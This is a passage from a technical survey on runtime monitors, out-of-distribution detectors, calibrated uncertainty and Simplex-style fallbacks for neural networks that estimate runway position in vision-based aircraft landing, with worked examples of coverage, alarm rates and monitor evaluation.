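When exchangeability fails, coverage can fall far below its target. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict chronic kidney disease, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on patients from the original data set, but between 21% and 25% on a different group of patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows, by resampling the test images, that a change in the mix of correct answers alone can break the guarantee. On a runway, the equivalent would be calibrating on calm days, when most offsets are small, and then flying in gusts.

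A shift can also raise coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) used slow traffic to calibrate predictions of vehicles' paths, with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was 89.7% in similar traffic and 99.8% at higher speeds, where vehicles follow straighter paths. The paper treats this as confirmation that the method is robust to shift, but the shift made the task easier. A developer who calibrated on fast traffic and then deployed the system in slow traffic should expect coverage to fall.

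Recalibrating on images from the new conditions restores the guarantee if those images are representative. In another experiment in the same paper, calibrating on half of the data from each unfamiliar pedestrian scene gave an average coverage of 90.9% on the other half. An airline could recalibrate this way for a new airport, but not for weather that changes during an approach.

If developers know how conditions will change, they can reweight the existing calibration images instead. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the weight as

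w(x) = (probability of x in operation) / (probability of x in calibration)

If wet runways at night rise from 0.1% of images to 10%, each such image gets a weight of 100. Only ten of 10,000 calibration images would show these conditions, but they would carry a tenth of the total weight. A condition absent from the calibration set can't receive any weight.

Other methods protect against a range of possible changes but produce wider intervals or larger sets of possible answers. In tests on 26 groups of images, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) found that the standard method missed its coverage target for some mixtures of the groups. A worst-case version met the target for every mixture, but its coverage was far higher than necessary. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026)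 derives lower limits on coverage using unlabelled images from the new conditions. These limits depend on the size of the shift, which no one on board can measure for an unanticipated hazard.

### When the uncertainty estimate fails with the network

The main objection to this kind of monitor is that the interval comes from the same network as the estimate. Valentin raises this objection in his thesis, arguing that an uncertainty estimate is itself a model output and so is reliable only where the model generalizes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) also lists excessive confidence in wrong answers among the weaknesses of deep networks. A photograph of a motorway may produce internal numbers much like those of a clearly visible runway. The network computes both the corners and their σ from these numbers, so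 it can place the corners metres away from any runway and still give a small σ.

The objection stands even when calibration results are good. Suppose 1% of images are unfamiliar, and the 95% intervals contain the truth in 96% of familiar images and in none of the unfamiliar ones. Overall coverage is 0.99 × 96%, or 95.04%, so the network passes a calibration test but fails on the images for which it needs a monitor. Conformal prediction doesn't help either, because its proof doesn't extend to images from another distribution, as Valentin acknowledges.

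One response is to look directly for disagreement within an ensemble or for unfamiliar inputs. Valentin and colleagues instead rely on their geometric check of the four corners. The check can reveal an error even when σ is small, but it still depends partly on σ because it divides each discrepancy between a predicted corner and the best-fitting pose by σ, then sums the squares. If σ is accurate, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, since there are two more image coordinates than unknowns. An alarm threshold of 9.2 then gives false alarms in 1% of normal images. If the true spread is 20% larger than stated, the false alarm rate rises to about 4%. If σ is twice as large as it should be, the corners must be roughly twice as inconsistent to cause an alarm.

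A σ that is too large is harmless under the one-sided rule but makes this check less sensitive. Valentin and colleagues prefer slight underconfidence because they say it keeps the check sensitive, but their own formula implies the opposite. A σ used in this way needs limits on both overestimation and underestimation.

Because the check can still miss a wrong pose, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, adapt a second tool from satellite navigation. A protection level is a limit on the position error that holds with a stated probability even if the check has missed a fault. The system is available only while this level is below the alert limit, the largest error that is tolerable for the operation. To calculate it, engineers list possible faults H, such as one misplaced corner, and give each a probability. The protection level is the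 smallest ℓ for which

sum over H of P(H) × P(error > ℓ and the check passes | H) ≤ risk budget

after they subtract an allowance from the budget for fault combinations that the list omits.

Suppose the budget is 10⁻⁷ and the only fault on the list has a probability of 10⁻³ per image. The check may then miss a dangerous error in at most one in 10,000 cases of that fault. If the fault is actually a hundred times as common, as it might be in unusual light, the risk is a hundred times the budget, but the calculated protection level doesn't reflect this. Bruvik and colleagues also show that the protection level is infinite unless engineers restrict the faults they consider, because the check can't detect a consistent shift of all the corners, however large. Engineers therefore have to rule out causes such as a parallel runway by other means before they can calculate a finite protection level.

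## Recognising inputs the network cannot handle

A parallel runway, a motorway or a scratched lens can cause a network to make errors without increasing its uncertainty estimate. Researchers have therefore built separate detectors for inputs that a network can't handle reliably. They call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, but disagree about what "out of distribution" means.

### What counts as out of distribution

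Under the usual definition, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not come from the distribution that produced the training images. Valentin tests this definition with a runway image that has an eagle in the top left corner. If no training image contains an eagle, this image could not have come from the training distribution, so it is OOD. But the eagle does not obscure the runway, and he expects the network to read it correctly.

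One reply is that the image is close enough to the training images to count as in distribution, but closeness is hard to define in pixels. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, cite a finding that even ordinary test images almost never lie between training images, so only the training images are unambiguously in distribution. Another reply is to widen the distribution to all feasible pictures of a runway, perhaps limited to clear weather and well before dusk. Valentin objects that someone can always add another condition, and that no finite training set covers such a distribution, so knowing that an image belongs to it is little help in predicting whether the network will be right.

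His own definition starts from the training procedure. Developers train several networks, varying the random starting weights, the selection of training images or details of the architecture. An input is in distribution if it belongs to a set of inputs for which

- a true answer exists,
- the networks' uncertainty estimates are very likely to be well calibrated, and
- the networks' predictions are close together.

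The two definitions give different verdicts on most of the awkward cases:

| Input | "Not drawn from the training distribution" | Valentin's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Runway with an eagle in the corner | Out, if no training image has an eagle | In, if the networks agree and their uncertainty holds |
| Cat | Out | Out, because a cat has no runway offset |
| Two adjacent runways | In, if the training images include such scenes | Out, unless something shows which runway is meant |
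| Snow at night, after training on snow by day and dry tarmac at night | Out, strictly speaking | Depends on how the networks perform |

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that airports with parallel runways contribute about 64% of the second version of the LARD landing data. To show the network which runway is meant, the team painted a small square in the corner of the image: red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. With that cue, the scene has a true answer, so it can move from out to in under Valentin's definition.

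The weak point of his definition is calibration, which is a property of a group of images, not a single image. The eagle picture might belong both to a well-calibrated group of daytime landings and to a badly calibrated group of images with large birds, and the definition doesn't specify which group to use. Nobody on board knows the true answer either, so agreement between networks is the only one of the three conditions that is easy to measure in flight.

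### Valentin's six desiderata

To make the definition usable, Valentin lists six desiderata for a detector. The first five should hold whenever it accepts an image:

1. The image contains every feature the prediction needs, and a true answer exists.
2. The network has encoded those features correctly.
3. It can combine them correctly, even in a new combination.
4. Retrained networks give similar predictions.
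5. The stated uncertainty is calibrated.
6. Developers have built the detector without labelled OOD examples.

There are tests for some of these. To check whether the detector notices missing features, developers can cover up a sideline in ordinary images and see whether the internal encoding shows that it is missing. To check new combinations, they pick a pair of feature values at random, remove every image with that pair from the training set, retrain, and test on the removed images. Valentin's program repeats this 20 times and requires performance to stay within 10% of normal each time. This is a sensible test, but it covers only features that someone has labelled and combinations that someone has photographed, so developers can't use it to check snow at night if they have no pictures of it.

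Calibration on unfamiliar images has no separate test. Valentin argues that a network will be calibrated on them if it is calibrated on ordinary data and meets the preceding desiderata, so the argument depends heavily on those desiderata. The ban on labelled OOD examples is meant to stop a detector from learning to recognise only the examples its developers thought of.

### How the main detectors work

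Most detectors compute a score for each image and reject it if the score crosses a threshold. Developers usually set this threshold so that the detector accepts most ordinary images.

The simplest score is output confidence. A classifier computes a value sᵢ for each category and turns these values into probabilities that add up to one, by dividing each e^(sᵢ) by the sum of all such terms. The system rejects the input if the highest probability is low. But the probabilities depend only on the differences between the values. An image with values of 12 and 4 gives the favoured category a probability of 99.97%, and so does an image with values of 2 and −6, even though the network responded much less strongly to the second image. The energy score keeps this information by using the logarithm of the sum of the e^(sᵢ) terms, which is about 12 for the first image and 2 for the second. A network that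 estimates an offset has no categories, so the nearest equivalent to output confidence is the uncertainty it reports.

Distance detectors compare the network's internal numbers, or features, with those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance takes the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together, and computes

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

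for a new feature vector z. If two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 gives a distance of 5 in the first feature and only 0.5 in the second. A simpler detector, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features and rejects anything outside them.

Reconstruction detectors reproduce each image with an autoencoder and use the difference between the original and the copy as the score. The autoencoder is trained only on familiar images, so it should reproduce unfamiliar ones badly. However, the score also depends on how much of the image is unusual and how hard it is to reproduce. An eagle of 20 by 20 pixels fills 0.8% of a 224-by-224 image and may barely change the score, while an autoencoder can often reproduce uniform grey fog quite well even though the fog hides the runway.

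Someone who wants to deceive the system can also design images that mislead the detector as well as the network.

### Why agreement between networks proves little

Ensemble detectors run several networks and reject images on which they disagree. If two networks put the aircraft 2 and 7 metres from the centreline, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement is good evidence of trouble. The reverse doesn't follow. Let y be the true offset, b an error that all the networks share, and e₁ and e₂ their individual errors. The difference between two predictions is

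(y + b + e₁) − (y + b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

An error shared by all the networks cancels out when their outputs are compared, so no comparison between them can reveal it. For example, five networks that rely on the same misleading shadow can all be wrong by 7 metres while their outputs differ by only 10 centimetres.

Valentin describes several ways this can happen without any shadow. Linear models fitted to the same data make similar predictions far outside it, because they all extend nearly the same straight line. A function that flattens out can also hide differences between networks. If the last step is 10·tanh(z), three networks with z values of 4, 7 and 30 all output an offset within a centimetre of 10 metres.

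His own runway design has a related weakness. Training pulls its encoders towards a standard normal distribution, and he notes that they may fall back to that distribution on images they can't interpret. The mean is then 0, which the head converts to an offset of 0 metres. Given a photograph of a motorway, every member of the ensemble could therefore place the aircraft on the centreline. The uncertainty estimate might still help, because a full fallback would also give a standard deviation of 1, which the head converts to about 8 metres.

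Valentin suggests making the networks differ by design, using five encoders that each have a different kind of activation function in a different layer. He thinks agreement between networks with entirely different building blocks would be even stronger evidence. This approach should reduce errors caused by a shared architecture, but it does much less to reduce those caused by shared training images.

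His detector computes how much of the ensemble's combined probability lies more than two standard deviations from the median encoder's estimate. If all five encoders agree perfectly, the figure is about 5%. He sets the alarm at 15%. One encoder that disagrees completely raises the figure to about 24%, which triggers the alarm. In an ensemble of ten, one such encoder raises it to only 14%, so developers who enlarge the ensemble would have to lower the threshold. The detector is untested, as is the rest of his runway model.

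### Feature collapse

A detector that measures distances between encodings fails under feature collapse, when the network gives a new input nearly the same encoding as a familiar one. Training rewards a network for separating images only where that improves its predictions on the training set, so the network can ignore differences that first appear in operation. A network trained on offsets up to 10 metres may encode a view from 12 metres much as it encodes one from 9, and then no detector that reads only the encoding can tell the two views apart.

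The proposed protection is a bi-Lipschitz condition. If f(x) is the encoding of image x, it requires

c·‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ C·‖x − x′‖

for all pairs of images, where c and C are fixed positive numbers. The right-hand side is the familiar limit on how fast the encoding can change, and the left-hand side forbids collapse. If c is 0.1 and a new image is 20 units from every training image, its encoding is at least 2 units from every training encoding.

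Developers can encourage this with a training penalty, which Valentin describes as unstable in practice, or with a fully reversible network, which he considers too restrictive and too demanding for the runway task. The most practical option is to use residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If the weights are scaled so that g changes at most L times as fast as its input, with L below 1, each layer preserves at least a fraction 1 − L of every distance. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With L = 0.5, ten layers are only certain to preserve about a thousandth of the original distance.

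A more basic problem is how to measure the distance between images. Suppose c is 0.1 and C is 0.8. A large but harmless shadow can move the image by 50 units, as in the earlier Lipschitz example, so the encoding must move by at least 5. If a distant runway marking disappears and 25 pixels change from white to black, the image moves by 5 units and the encoding by at most 4. A distance detector would therefore react to the shadow before the missing marking. Valentin acknowledges that the distance would have to measure differences in meaning, which are hard to define. A pixel-based condition also makes the encoding preserve information about shadows, contrary to the aim of discarding style.

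The condition also cannot hold for all images once a network has reduced them to a few numbers, because no continuous function can turn 50,176 brightness values into an offset and a yaw without giving some different images the same output. Developers can either impose the condition only on wide intermediate layers or hope that it holds for realistic images.

Valentin also proposes a direct test. Developers remove the images with the largest and smallest 10% of offsets, train on the rest, and find the interval that contains the middle 98% of the resulting encodings. The network passes if at most 2% of the removed images fall inside this interval. However, a network can fail without any collapse. If it extrapolates perfectly but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of half a metre, about 12% of the removed images fall inside, because many of them lie close to the cut-off.

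### What learning theory allows

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when an algorithm can learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from familiar data alone. In their model, an OOD input belongs to none of the categories seen in training, and a share π of the inputs in operation is OOD. The algorithm is given neither π nor any OOD examples in training. They call detection learnable for a range of situations if some algorithm approaches the performance of the best available detector as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every situation in the range.

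They proved that this is impossible when the range includes every possible situation, because familiar and OOD inputs may overlap. Suppose a certain kind of hazy image makes up 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of OOD ones, and let π be the share of all inputs that are OOD. Accepting all such images causes errors on 0.5π of inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on 0.1(1 − π). Rejecting them therefore causes fewer errors only if π is above one sixth. The training data contain no information about π, so collecting more doesn't help.

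Even when the training and OOD distributions do not overlap, Fang and colleagues found that fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the number of possible images has almost two million digits, so the result is of little practical help. The results are more encouraging when OOD images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style, a condition that a picture of a cat meets far better than a picture of a motorway. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

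Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find the earlier theory too pessimistic. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several problems that are unlearnable in the uniform sense are learnable in the non-uniform sense, and they give algorithms for the learnable cases. The difference matters for certification because a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will occur may also not know how much data is enough.

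### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should try to detect the network's errors directly. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and a perfect monitor as one that rejects every input outside that scope. An offset estimate is never exactly right, so the runway network would need a tolerance, such as the 1 metre that a proof about the steering controller might assume. The eagle image is then within scope if the network's estimate is within a metre of the true offset.

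To find out how far the two aims differ, they used three sets of small images showing objects or house numbers. They combined each with nine OOD sets. Three of these had new categories, three had changes such as blur or extra brightness, and three had adversarial examples. With two network architectures, this made 54 scenarios. They then used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch.

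Even when the OOD images came from new categories, which the network necessarily misclassifies, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The rest were errors on familiar images. The detector did worse on altered images and adversarial examples, and it also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly. In one example, a moderate brightness setting reduced the network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a detector that rejected all the brightened images would have wrongly rejected four out of five.

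The 93% would probably be lower in operation, because OOD images are likely to be much rarer there than in such experiments. Suppose a network misclassifies 6% of familiar images and every OOD image. With 10,000 of each, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 OOD images, it catches 100 of 700, or 14%.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking depended on whether the aim was to detect OOD inputs or to catch the network's errors. OOD scores are therefore a poor guide to which detector will catch the most errors. They recommend leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a monitor. For the Outside-the-Box monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% without a noticeable increase in false alarms. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study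 of how to set alarm thresholds, also defines a good monitor by the errors it rejects.

Guérin and colleagues argue convincingly for scoring monitors by how well they detect the network's errors, but this requires labelled images. A monitor tuned to the errors in a test set can still miss errors under conditions that the test set lacks. The score can also penalise a monitor for rejecting outputs that are correct only by luck. If a network reports 0 metres for every foggy image, it is correct whenever the aircraft happens to be centred, and a monitor that sensibly rejects those images scores worse. Guérin and colleagues themselves suggest including OOD images when measuring how well a monitor detects errors.

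### Benchmarks and runway experiments

Until recently, researchers often tested detectors under conditions too different for a fair comparison. *OpenOOD* (2022) addressed this by putting more than 30 methods into one program. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the comparison to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It also introduced a harder setting in which a detector must reject new categories but accept familiar ones whose appearance has changed. A runway monitor, for example, should reject a motorway but accept a snowy runway. All current methods had difficulty with this setting. Training on altered copies of the images helped in both this setting and the standard one.

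Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on runway detection in 2026. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. By a strict standard for the position of the box around the runway, it was wrong on 20% of them. One monitor used the aircraft's known position and attitude to check whether it was inside the permitted approach path. Another checked four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and the number of edges. The last one drew boxes around the detector's internal features for correct detections. Their results, converted into shares of the wrong and the correct images, are:

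| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would do about as well as either of the first two. Only the monitor of internal features was clearly better than chance. The evidence that the monitors complement one another is weak. Dario and colleagues infer it from a combined benefit that is nearly the sum of the separate ones, but three independent random filters that rejected wrong results at the same rates would together catch about 51% of them. They say the monitors reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

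The monitor of image properties reacted strongly to artificial fog, noise and blur, but it did not reliably separate wrong results from correct ones. In the heaviest fog, it rejected 96% of the wrong results and 94% of the correct ones. The monitor of internal features failed badly under the heaviest noise, where it rejected 6% of the wrong results and 46% of the correct ones. This is probably because it examines only the runways the detector has found, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the detector miss the runway.

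Valentin and colleagues (2026) took DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained without labels on 142 million images, and trained it further to find runway corners. The median corner error on test images was 1.9 pixels, compared with 3.2 for the same architecture trained from scratch. Pretraining makes the usual definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) even harder to apply, because the pretraining images very probably include eagles and cats.

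The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The team broke these descriptions down into 512 recurring patterns, with at most eight per patch. They classed a pattern as content if it appeared about equally often in images from four different sources, such as a flight simulator and satellite maps, and otherwise as style. Content patterns carried 82% of the weight in the pretrained network's corner predictions and 80% in those of the network trained from scratch, so reliance on content doesn't explain why the pretrained network was more accurate.

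The detector checks which patterns appear in the parts of the image that the network used for its prediction. Each selected pattern can only raise the probability that the image is acceptable, and an image with none of them is rejected by default. With 34 patterns, the detector achieved an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that a random image with a runway scored higher than a random image without one 96% of the time. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that rejects 5% of the images with a runway would accept about 20% of those without one.

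The team trained the detector on labelled bad examples, made by cropping landing images so that all four runway corners were outside the picture. This breaks Valentin's earlier rule against using labelled OOD data. A missing runway is also easier to detect than a motorway or the wrong parallel runway. The team calls images that lack the expected runway features "out of model scope", whereas Guérin and colleagues use the term for images on which the network is wrong. The network can still make a bad estimate when the image shows a complete runway. The mean corner error of 4.4 pixels, more than twice the median, indicates that it sometimes did, and the AUROC doesn't show whether the detector would have rejected those images.

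## Monitors, fallbacks and the action taken after a warning

A monitor's warning helps only if it comes early enough and the aircraft has a safe alternative, such as braking, climbing away or following a simpler guidance function. If a monitor correctly rejects the runway network's latest estimate, the autopilot still has to steer, and without another source of guidance the aircraft is no safer than before.

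How early depends on how the aircraft is moving. If it drifts sideways at s metres per second, the monitor takes t₁ seconds to react, and the fallback then brings the drift steadily to zero over t₂ seconds, the aircraft moves a further

s·(t₁ + t₂/2)

metres. With a drift of 2 metres per second, a reaction time of 1 second and a recovery time of 3 seconds, that is 5 metres. An aircraft that must stay within 10 metres of the centreline therefore has to trigger the fallback before it is 5 metres off. At a ground speed of 20 metres per second and a yaw of 15 degrees, the drift is 5.2 metres per second and the distance is 13 metres. The aircraft can then go beyond its limit even if it was on the centreline when the trouble began.

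### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers had the Simplex architecture long before they used deep networks. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces it to work by Seto in 1998 and Sha in 2001. Sha described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee but normally runs the system, a simple controller that stands by for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them.

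The hard part is deciding when to switch to the simple controller. Let S be the set of safe states, and G the smaller set of states from which the simple controller is known to keep the system in S. Before each command takes effect, the monitor computes every state the system could reach by the next decision. If all of them lie in G, the command goes through. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over while the system is still in G. A system that starts in G therefore never leaves S, however bad the complex controller's commands are.

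This guarantee depends on the predictions. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes reachable states for autonomous vehicles during operation, assuming that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time. If that vehicle brakes hard, the real system may reach a state that the calculation left out.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that a simple fallback controller is safe. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a related safeguard, in which the system can always revert to the last safe trajectory it computed.

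A camera network creates a more basic difficulty, because a Simplex monitor needs the aircraft's true state. If the network outputs an offset of 2 metres when the true offset is 9, a monitor that relies on the same number will not detect the error. The monitor needs another source of position, but Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep networks. Cofer (2020) raises the same doubt in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

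The second source can be less precise. Following a centreline smoothly may require accuracy to within a few decimetres, while keeping the aircraft on the runway may require only a couple of metres. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the fallback and the main controller need not provide equivalent functions, so a fallback that only brakes in a straight line may be enough.

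### The ASTM pattern

The standards organisation ASTM turned this idea into a design pattern for unmanned aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269, calls the approach run-time assurance. It applies to any "complex function" that developers did not build to accepted aviation standards, including a neural network. Four trusted components surround that function:

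- an input manager, which checks incoming data;
- a safety monitor;
- a switch;
- one or more recovery functions, which are fallbacks in the sense used here.

ASTM defines an inner threshold that triggers the fallback and an outer bound that, if crossed, counts as failure of the whole system. In the first example above, these are 5 and 10 metres. After a switch, the fallback may bring the aircraft back inside the threshold and return control to the network, or it may only hold the aircraft safely between the two limits. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that in classic Simplex the simple controller kept control for good, and it adds rules for switching back. Switching back is risky because an aircraft staying near the threshold could switch back and forth many times. Designers can prevent this by switching to the fallback at 5 metres and returning control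 only below 3.

Designers also have to compute where the protection works. If Mⱼ is the set of conditions in which monitor j can detect misbehaviour, and Fᵢ the set in which fallback i can keep the aircraft safe, the coverage is

(F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

and the aircraft may use the complex function only inside it. A satellite-based monitor might cover every runway with good reception, and a braking fallback every speed at which the aircraft can stop in time. The formula doesn't match monitors with fallbacks, however. A monitor that takes two seconds and a fallback that must start within one can both cover a condition and still fail together. ASTM's separate timing requirement has to catch this, because it makes designers account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

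Nagarajan and colleagues add that the monitor, switch and fallback need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If a wrong offset could be catastrophic, the monitor must meet the standard for catastrophic failures. Using a monitor helps when it is a few hundred lines of conventional code. If it is another trained network, like many of the detectors for unfamiliar images, the developer still has to certify a trained network.

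### Checks against sensors, maps and physics

Conventional code can compare the network's estimate with several things, the simplest of which is the previous estimate. If the aircraft can't drift faster than 5 metres per second and the camera takes ten images a second, the offset can't change by more than half a metre between images. If the estimate jumps from 3 to 7 metres between images, at least one of the two values must be wrong. This check won't catch a wrong estimate that drifts by only 2 metres per second.

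An inertial sensor measures acceleration, and software can add up its readings to track position without the camera. This provides an excellent check for a few seconds but quickly becomes less useful as errors accumulate. A constant error b in the measured acceleration causes a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. With b = 0.02 metres per second squared, the position error is 25 centimetres after 5 seconds, 1 metre after 10 and 9 metres after 30.

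Maps give the width and direction of the runway. If the compass and map give a yaw of 1 degree but the network estimates 8 degrees, one of the sources is wrong. A satellite position accurate to a few metres can also rule out a parallel runway hundreds of metres away, which the geometric check of the four corners can't do.

A monitor can also check the runway markings against one another. If the sidelines are 45 metres apart, and a and b are the estimated distances to the left and right lines, then a + b should be 45, and the aircraft's offset to the right of the centreline is (a − b)/2. For an aircraft 3 metres to the right, the network should report a = 25.5 and b = 19.5. If it mistakes the edge of a shadow for the right sideline and reports b = 14.5, the sum is only 40, and the monitor can reject the estimate. But if the network places both lines 4 metres too far to the right, it reports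 a = 21.5 and b = 23.5. The sum is still 45, so this check misses the error, even though the calculated offset is now −1 metre. Adding the centreline to the check helps only if the network doesn't shift that too.

### How many alarms are real

All these checks produce false alarms. Take a million images, with one wrong estimate per thousand, and a monitor that rejects 95% of wrong estimates and 1% of correct ones:

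| | Estimate wrong | Estimate correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects | 950 | 9,990 |
| Monitor accepts | 50 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are real. This share falls as the network becomes more accurate. With one wrong estimate per million and the same monitor, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real, so a pilot who sees the alarms will have little reason to believe any of them.

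It can still be right to act on them. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, h the probability that ignoring a real one leads to an accident, and g the probability that the fallback itself leads to one. Acting is safer when

q·h > g

If h is one in a hundred and g, for a go-around, is one in a million, then q·h is about 870 in a million. This is greater than g, so the pilot should abandon the landing even though the alarm is probably false. But a two-minute approach at ten images a second has 1,200 images and therefore about 12 false alarms, so hardly any aircraft would land if pilots followed this rule.

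Designers can reduce false warnings by requiring, say, three alarms within five consecutive images. If false alarms are independent, about ten in a million groups of five images meet this condition by chance, and at most about 1.2% of approaches would have a false warning. The rule detects 99.9% of errors that last at least five images, again assuming independence, and delays the warning by a few tenths of a second. It misses errors that last only one or two images, but those rarely move an aircraft far.

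Successive images are nearly the same, though, so independence is a poor assumption. If false alarms come in runs of ten, the 9,990 false alarms form about 1,000 runs, and each run triggers the warning, which gives more than one warning per approach. Errors also persist across images. If a monitor can't detect 4% of errors because they shift every marking consistently, it will miss them in every image, and filtering can't bring the miss rate below 4%. Testers should therefore count episodes as well as images, since a thousand wrong images may come from only ten shadows.

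### Judging a monitor by its effect on the system

Counts of alarms don't show whether anyone is safer. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can. They score the safety of what follows from each estimate, S, and the progress of the mission, M, and then average three differences over the test data:

- **Safety gain**: S with the monitor minus S without it
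- **Residual hazard**: S with a perfect network minus S with the monitored one
- **Availability cost**: M without the monitor minus M with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor. If every wrong estimate counts as equally dangerous, the million images above give a safety gain of 0.00095, a residual hazard of 0.00005 and an availability cost of 0.00999. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), among others, uses these measures, in its case for a monitor in cars.

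Guerin and colleagues show how much depends on what S and M stand for. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and an emergency system brakes when a network detects someone in the car's path. The monitor checks the image's contrast and whether successive detections are consistent, and it stops the car if either check fails. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, glare and rain.

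Another experiment concerns a drone that has lost track of its position over a city. A network labels each part of a camera image as road, building, vegetation and so on, and the program proposes landing zones. The monitor re-examines each zone at full resolution and rejects any in which it finds road or building. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The test used 420 images, most of them with added blur, fog or other disturbances.

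| Test | What they scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Pedestrian | The whole drive | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Each proposed zone | 0.805 | 0.195 | not applicable |
| Drone | The zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not applicable |

When evaluated on individual images, the car's monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little downside. Over whole drives, it prevents only half of the accidents, and availability falls by 80% because a single false alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. The accident figures are based on only about eight collisions, and the simulated car stops instantly, which makes the monitor look more effective than it would if braking took time.

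The drone's monitor removes about 80% of the hazard when the hazard is measured over proposed landing zones, but only a third when it is measured over the places where the drone comes down. If the monitor rejects a good zone, the drone may be left with only a worse one or the parachute. Here g is large, so a false alarm reduces safety as well as availability, and for some images the safety gain was negative.

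The same Toulouse group reported mixed early results in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021), where the monitor rejected large areas of road that the network had overlooked but missed many others. In *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet fitted three existing kinds of monitor to the landing system and proposed judging them by the safety of the whole system.

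The runway-detection experiment by Dario and colleagues uses the same measures but scores each image separately. The three monitors together rejected about 41% of all images. The effect on an actual landing could be smaller or larger than this percentage implies. An autopilot can bridge scattered gaps of a tenth of a second, but an aircraft outside the permitted approach path usually stays outside for a while, so the monitor that checks for this would reject many images in a row.

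### Taxiing with a badly trained network

Cofer's presentation describes a complete system for a task close to the runway example. A network estimates the position of the centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate while taxiing. Three monitors track the distance from the centreline by other means: one adds up satellite velocity measurements, one finds the painted line with conventional image processing, and one adds up inertial measurements. A selector uses whichever monitor has the highest confidence. A second component then commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The developers generated both components from formal specifications, with a proof of correctness.

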